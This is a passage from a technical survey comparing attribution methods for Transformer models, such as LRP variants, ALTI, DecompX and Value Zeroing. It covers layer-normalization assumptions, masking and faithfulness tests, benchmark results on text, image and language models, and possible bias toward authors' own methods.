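The ranking of the two rules reverses between GPT-2 and Llama, and it also reverses between the larger models of both families. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the architectures share most components. Their test rewards agreement with grammar, so their findings don't directly contradict the leave-one-out result, but they suggest that neither rule is best for all models.

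Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) chose the value-only rule for image models because it preserved 0.82 of the total relevance, compared with 0.29 for the softmax rule. They chose it even though the softmax rule was better at locating the object in the image on ViT-B. In the example with "who", CP-LRP also preserves the total exactly, but it assigns no relevance to the deciding word.

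In models of gene activity in single cells, it made little difference whether attention weights were held fixed or handled with AttnLRP's rule. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores of 1.198, 1.085 and 4.948 with fixed weights, and 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140 with AttnLRP's rule. Swapping the rules in one part of another model barely changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946.

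Another omission is word order. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for Transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands. Many current language models add this information only to queries and keys, so it affects the output only through the attention weights. In such models, a method that holds the attention weights fixed cannot attribute any of the output to position.

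### The frozen divisor in layer normalization

The decompositions also hold the standard deviation in each layer normalization fixed. Suppose one token supplies (3, 0) and another supplies (0, 4), and a simplified normalization divides their sum by its length, 5. The output is (0.6, 0.8), and the class score is its first number, 0.6.

| Token | Score with frozen divisor | Gradient-times-input | Drop in score if removed |
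|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0 | −0.38 | −0.40 |

The second token adds nothing to the first dimension, but it lowers the class score by increasing the divisor. Freezing the divisor leaves out this effect, much as fixing the attention weights leaves out the effect of "who". Gradient-times-input includes it, but its scores add up to zero instead of 0.6.

They do so because normalization cancels any change in the overall size of its input. Ali and colleagues derived how much relevance survives when gradient-times-input passes through layer normalization:

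$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the input and output, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant to prevent division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of one millionth, only about a millionth of the total remains. Nishankar and colleagues warn that this failure is easy to overlook, because a map whose scores sum to zero can still highlight the right object. Their software stops if any normalization does not follow the frozen-divisor rule.

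Ali and colleagues tested the two assumptions separately. They started with a text of unknown-word tokens, restored the original words from most to least relevant, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way:

| What the method holds fixed | SST-2 | IMDB | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
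| Divisor | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Freezing the divisor brings most of the improvement. Freezing the attention weights as well adds between 0.001 and 0.015 on each of the nine datasets.

Achtibat and colleagues also freeze the divisor. Their derivation for this approximates the normalization around an input of zero, where changing one dimension has no effect on the others. It therefore assumes away the interaction that freezing the divisor ignores. The experiments support the practice better than the derivation does.

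The error from the divisor is probably also smaller in BERT. Before the first normalization in BERT-base, the vectors from all other tokens together are on average less than a third as long as the token's own, so removing one of them usually changes the divisor only slightly. But a change in one query can move nearly all of a head's attention weight from one token to another.

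## How the methods rank when tested against each other

On BERT, masking tests fairly consistently rank DecompX above ALTI and ALTI above GlobEnc. This order does not hold on other models. ALTI does worse than random scores on one image classifier, and plain attention weights rank near the top on a language model with 70 billion parameters. The results also depend on how a test hides tokens, and most comparisons come from researchers introducing one of the competing methods.

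### Masking tests on text

Modarressi and colleagues compared the main methods on four text datasets using fine-tuned BERT-base models. The table gives AOPC from the same masking test as DecompX's ablations, so higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
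| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

On SST-2, the first five methods that both teams tested keep the order that Ferrando and colleagues had found for ALTI and its competitors.

GlobEnc was validated against gradient-times-input, a saliency score that performs little better than GlobEnc in these tests. The two score about the same on SST-2 (0.310 for gradient-times-input and 0.307 for GlobEnc), and gradient-times-input leads by at most 0.046 on the other datasets. DecompX scores about twice as high as either on SST-2. GlobEnc's correlation of 0.77 with saliency therefore shows agreement with a mediocre measure, and a better method would have to disagree with that measure fairly often.

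The order changes somewhat when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first, a test in which a smaller drop is better. DecompX still ranks first on all four datasets, and ALTI comes second on three. But on MNLI, integrated gradients falls from second place to nearly last, with a drop of 0.203, compared with 0.205 for GlobEnc and 0.104 for DecompX. A method can evidently identify the words that matter most to the model and still rank the least important ones poorly.

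In a third test, Modarressi and colleagues trained a new BERT model on only the tokens each method ranked highest, the top 20 percent for single texts and the top 40 percent for pairs of texts. On SST-2, the new model's accuracy was 92.2 percent with tokens selected by DecompX, 88.3 with ALTI, 72.4 with GlobEnc and 64.6 with integrated gradients. The original model, given whole sentences, scored 92.9 percent.

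An advantage of this test is that the new model is trained on shortened texts, so the texts it is tested on resemble its training data. But the test measures whether the selected words reveal the label, which they could do even if the original model did not use them. It also favors explanations that depend on the predicted class. If the original model classifies a mixed review as negative, DecompX selects mainly the negative words, so the selection itself reveals that prediction.

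### How much of the lead comes from the sign

DecompX was the only method in this comparison whose scores could be negative. Gradient methods can also give negative scores if one sums the components of each token's gradient-times-input vector, but Modarressi and colleagues used the vector's length, which is never negative.

The accuracy figures suggest that the sign of a word's score matters. Averaged over all masking levels, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell to 40.8 percent with DecompX's ranking, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. With the other methods it stayed between 57.7 and 67.1 percent. Hiding words at random can make a model uncertain, but it should not make it wrong more often than right. A method without signed scores hides words that support the prediction together with words that oppose it. DecompX hides the supporting words first and leaves the opposing ones, so the model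 switches to the other class.

Separating support from opposition is a strength, and users often want that information. But the comparison cannot show how much of DecompX's lead would remain if the gradient methods also gave signed scores. Integrated gradients was also at a disadvantage because it ran with a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps, while Ferrando and colleagues had used 100.

### The faithfulness violation test

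Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that a faithful explanation must correctly identify both how important a token is and whether it raises or lowers the model's confidence. They tested the direction of the effect directly, whereas earlier tests had checked only importance.

Their test takes the token $j^*$ whose score $w_{j^*}$ is largest in absolute value, removes it and records the change in the probability of the predicted class:

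$$\Delta=p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus j^*)$$

The explanation fails if $w_{j^*}$ and $\Delta$ have opposite signs. Suppose a model predicts that a review containing "good service" and "horrible garbage" is negative, and removing "good" makes the model more confident. If a method gives "good" the highest score and that score is positive, this is a violation. A method that can give "good" a large negative score passes.

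Attention weights and value-weighted attention are never negative, so they fail every time their top token counts against the prediction. They did worst among the nine methods Liu and colleagues tested across six tasks and eight kinds of model. In two models that answer questions about images, they failed in about 40 percent of cases, not far from the 50 percent or so expected by chance if the top token had no consistent effect. For Transformers, the test used value-weighted attention from the last layer only, and combining layers might have changed the top token.

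An ablation shows how much the sign contributes. Liu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, by the sign of the gradient alone, or by the gradient's absolute size. The failure rates in percent were:

| Score | Yelp (reviews) | AG News (topics) | VQA 2.0 (questions about images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight times sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
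| Weight times size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight times gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Multiplying by the sign leaves the top token unchanged, so the improvement in the second row comes entirely from labelling that token correctly. Multiplying by the size changes which token ranks first but keeps every score positive, and it reduces failures at least as much. The missing sign is therefore only part of the problem. Attention weights also often select a token that has little effect, and removing it can slightly raise or lower the probability. Together, the two corrections remove most failures.

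GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing were not among the nine methods, but they share the limitation because none produces negative scores. DecompX could pass the test. Contribution weights can be negative, but their sign describes a token's effect on an attention layer's output. A token can reinforce that output and still count against the predicted class.

The test counts a change of 0.001 in the probability as much as a change of 0.5, and it ignores every token except the top-ranked one. But looking only at that token reveals errors that other tests miss. Liu and colleagues found that explanations with many violations scored almost the same on comprehensiveness and sufficiency as those with few, because these measures average over many tokens and the second-ranked token usually had the right sign.

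Value-weighted attention claims to measure only how much a token adds to a vector, without regard to class, so it is debatable whether it should have to pass this test. But people tend to read a highlighted word as a reason for the prediction, and a failure rate of 30 or 40 percent is a serious problem for that use.

### Image classifiers

Mehri and colleagues tested GlobEnc, ALTI, DecompX and rollout against gradient methods on three image classifiers. These models split a picture into square patches and treat each as a token. EVA Large and ViT Base recognize everyday objects, and the third model labels bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The tests removed patches in order of importance (deletion) or added them to an empty image (insertion). Another test measured how well the scores outlined the object.

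In their original forms, the methods developed for text generally did worse than GenAtt, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients before rollout. ALTI was competitive on EVA Large but worse than random scores on ViT Base, where nearly all of its scores were zero. GlobEnc showed the opposite pattern because its vanishing scores occurred on EVA Large.

Mehri and colleagues blame ALTI's failure on replacing negative values with zero, combined with multiplying across layers. This cannot be the whole explanation if ALTI was run as originally defined, because it scales every row to sum to 1, which should keep the scores from all vanishing. Either the scaling was missing, or almost the entire score went to a token that doesn't represent part of the image, such as the classification token.

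DecompX doesn't multiply scores across layers, but its maps were noisy when it started from the first layer and much clearer when it started later. DecompX with SkipPLUS, which adds up only the maps that start in the second half of the model, did best in most of the tests. On EVA Large, a method combining attention and gradients did slightly better on the insertion test.

This success is hard to reconcile with the theory behind DecompX. Starting in the middle of the model treats each position as if it still held only its own patch, although half of the layers have already mixed in others. The method therefore works better on images without part of the tracking that distinguishes it. ALTI-Logit showed something similar on text, where ignoring the earlier mixing usually did little harm.

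The insertion tests may not separate methods well. Random scores did almost as well as good ones on them, because an image model can often recognize an object from a random selection of patches. Deletion is harder for random scores, because the model can often still recognize the object after losing random patches. Mehri and colleagues also found that methods that did well on one test tended to do worse on the other. The researchers explained the score of the correct label even when the model had chosen a different one, which gives class-specific methods an advantage over GlobEnc and ALTI.

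### Language models and the density of scores

Researchers have rarely tested GlobEnc, ALTI or DecompX on current language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares Value Zeroing with other methods on Llama and Mistral models. It also reports a flaw in a kind of masking test that uses the attribution scores themselves, not only their order.

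The sufficiency version of this "soft" test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. The comprehensiveness version removes each token with that same probability and measures how far the output moves. A method that gives high scores to many tokens therefore has an advantage in both versions, because it keeps more of the text in the first and removes more of it in the second.

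Suppose that two methods pick the same ten words out of 100 and give each a score of 1. The first method gives each of the other 90 words 0.1, and the second gives them 0.5. The first keeps 19 words on average and the second keeps 55, so the second will probably score higher on sufficiency even though both rank the words identically.

On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words, gradient methods about 20 and Value Zeroing 8. As expected with more words kept, random scores reached 0.132 on sufficiency, ahead of Value Zeroing at 0.032 and every other established method.

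To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $a$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $n$ tokens:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j^{\,a}=\pi$$

For a share of 32.5 percent, the first method in the example needs a power of 0.6 and the second a power of 2. Both methods then give the other words a score of 0.25, so the difference disappears. The final result averages over shares from 5 to 95 percent.

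The table shows the corrected scores for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over five datasets. Higher is better in both columns, unlike in the older definition of sufficiency. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention-like weights with value vectors and gradients.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
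| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Attention weights rank first on sufficiency and a close second on comprehensiveness, which is very different from the results for BERT. Value Zeroing clearly beats random scores on sufficiency but does not beat them on comprehensiveness.

The results may mean that attention weights explain large models better than small ones, but the test may also be weak. Huang and Chan argue that their correction does not simply reward evenly spread scores, because random scores are the most even and still do poorly. On comprehensiveness, though, random scores beat both gradient methods in the table. The correction fixes the average score but not how the scores are distributed around it, so some bias towards dense scores may remain.

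Attention and Value Zeroing also did best in an ordinary deletion test, which uses only the ranking of the words. Huang and Chan removed words in order of importance and counted how often the model changed its answer. Value Zeroing came first on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.286 against 0.231 for random scores, and attention weights came first on Mistral-7B. When Huang and Chan instead added words to an empty text, gradient methods came first on both models.

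Another version of the soft test holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original text. Removing a token then changes only what it passes on, as value-weighted methods assume. On Llama-3.1-8B, Value Zeroing had the best comprehensiveness, at 0.532, compared with 0.516 for attention weights. On Mistral-7B, it scored 0.609, the same as attention weights and hardly better than the 0.602 for random scores.

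### A 2026 benchmark with a value-based method

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, tested a method that uses value vectors on models that reason about images in text. Their method, VTRACE, scores how much token $j$ contributes to token $i$ in a way that resembles a contribution weight. In each layer it computes

$$\frac{1}{\|z_i\|}\Big[\sum_h\alpha^h_{i,j}\big(f^h(x_j)-\bar f^h\big)\,z_i^\top\Big]_+$$

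where the subscript $+$ means that negative results become zero. The vector $\bar f^h$ is the average transformed value vector of all image tokens if $j$ belongs to the image, and of all text tokens if $j$ belongs to the text. Subtracting it removes what the tokens of one kind have in common. VTRACE averages these scores over layers and then adds up the influence that passes through intermediate words of the answer, much as CAGE does.

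On six sets of visual reasoning questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, Yuan and colleagues removed or restored the top-ranked image and text tokens and measured the likelihood of the model's original response. The averages over the six sets were:

| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.61 | 0.18 |

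The value vectors are probably not the main reason for VTRACE's lead. Without the paths through intermediate words, its score for restoring tokens fell from 0.61 to 0.47, lower than rollout's. Skipping the subtraction of the average lowered the score by only 0.01. The comparison also left out value-weighted attention, GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX. Among the recent tests on language models, the removal tests in *Contribution Weights* give more direct evidence about value-weighted scores.

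### What takes the place of a hidden token

A masking test also measures how the model responds to whatever replaces the hidden token. Modarressi and colleagues chose BERT's mask token because it appears in pre-training. But pre-training masks only a small share of the tokens in a text, while keeping just the top 10 percent on SST-2 meant masking 90 percent. Accuracy still fell by only 2.6 points when they used DecompX to choose which tokens to keep, so the model can handle such heavily masked texts if the right words remain.

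Unnatural inputs would do little harm to a ranking if they affected every method equally. A 2026 audit of image classifiers suggests that they do not. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained models to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They explained a small image Transformer, ViT-Tiny, with rollout and three other models with Grad-CAM. Then they removed the top-ranked pixels, either setting them to zero or blurring them. The table gives the average probability of the predicted class during removal, so lower is better:

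| Method and model | Set to zero | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout on ViT-Tiny | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Rollout drops from a clear first place to third. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small defect leaves traces of it, which penalizes a method that marks the defect precisely. Setting a pixel to zero makes more sense on these images, where zero already represents the background, than on ordinary photographs, which have no equivalent value.

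The audit cannot rank rollout against Grad-CAM in general, because it applied them to different models. It applied a third method, RISE, to all four models. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records how the prediction changes. When the test hid pixels by setting them to zero, RISE scored 0.09 on ViT-Tiny, much better than rollout's 0.22. However, RISE also hides pixels by setting them to zero, and it needed 4,000 runs of the model per image.

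On a second dataset, photographs of manufactured objects, rollout overlapped most with the defects people marked but was the least faithful of the four pairs by the deletion test, with the worst score (0.770). The audit used only one training run per model on this dataset.

Researchers have tried to limit the problem in several ways, each with a drawback. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three replacements: deleting the token, blocking attention to it and inserting a mask token. Averaging makes a result depend less on any one replacement but can hide disagreement among the three. Mehri and colleagues left patches out of the image entirely and kept the positions of the others, which avoids black squares the model might mistake for content. Soft tests set the input vectors of randomly selected tokens to zero, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the resulting inputs may still differ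 from natural text.

### Do authors favor their own methods?

Of the four papers here that introduced a method or an extension, three ranked it first in most of their main tests. The fourth, by Huang and Chan, ranked Grad-ELLM first on average for comprehensiveness but not for sufficiency. The new methods ranked well partly because researchers seldom publish one that loses, but some of the choices in these papers also helped them.

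Huang and Chan tried combining 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers in Grad-ELLM and picked the number that worked best for each model and dataset, but they ran most of the competing methods with default settings. Choosing a setting by its test result tends to inflate that result, and Grad-ELLM's lead over attention weights on the 70-billion-parameter model is only 0.004. Mehri and colleagues also chose the middle layer as SkipPLUS's starting point after trying other layers on the models in their comparison, but they used the same rule for all models.

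VTRACE's final step rescales the scores of image and text tokens according to how much the response's likelihood falls when either kind is missing. The test measures the same likelihood. The step contributes little, lowering the removal score from 0.200 to 0.187, but no competing method was given this information.

Modarressi and colleagues left out SHAP and LIME, citing earlier work that had found them slow and unreliable. But Eggen and colleagues found that SHAP did much better than attention weights on BERT, so SHAP might have outperformed some of the methods in the table.

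Results from researchers with no method to promote would be more convincing. Liu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues introduced tests rather than explanation methods, but neither team tested GlobEnc, ALTI or DecompX. The evidence that DecompX is better than ALTI on text comes from DecompX's developers. The evidence that ALTI is better than GlobEnc is more reliable because it comes from both ALTI's developers and GlobEnc's, who had no reason to favor ALTI.

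### What each method includes

The methods also differ greatly in speed. For one IMDb review on Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and Chan needed 0.3 seconds for attention weights, 0.6 for gradient-times-input, 6.5 for integrated gradients and 45 for Value Zeroing. In the table below, a "run" is one pass of the text through the model, and $n$ is the number of tokens.

| Method | What it includes | Sign | Cost | Tested on |
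|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Attention pattern only | No | One run | Text, speech and image models |
| Value-weighted attention | Attention and value vectors in one layer | No | One run | BERT, translation, speech, language models |
| Rollout | Attention weights and a fixed half residual, all layers | No | One run | BERT, image models, Qwen3-VL |
| GlobEnc | Value vectors, both residuals and both normalizations, all layers | No | One run, $n^2$ vectors per layer | BERT, ELECTRA, image models |
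| ALTI | Value vectors, first residual and first normalization, closeness to the output, all layers | No | One run, $n^2$ vectors per layer | BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, image models |
| Value Zeroing | Whole layer with fixed attention weights | No | About $n$ extra runs | BERT, GPT-2, speech, Llama, Mistral |
| DecompX | Whole model and classifier with fixed attention weights | Yes, for each class | One run, $n^2$ vectors per layer, larger inside feed-forward networks | BERT, RoBERTa, image models |
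| Contribution weights | Attention, length and direction in one layer | Yes, relative to the layer's output | One run | Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek |
| AttnLRP | Whole model, including an estimate for the attention weights | Yes, for each output | One run forward and one backward | BERT, Llama, Mixtral, image models, Qwen3-VL |
| Gradient-times-input | Whole model, for small changes | Only if components are added up | One run forward and one backward | Text and image models |
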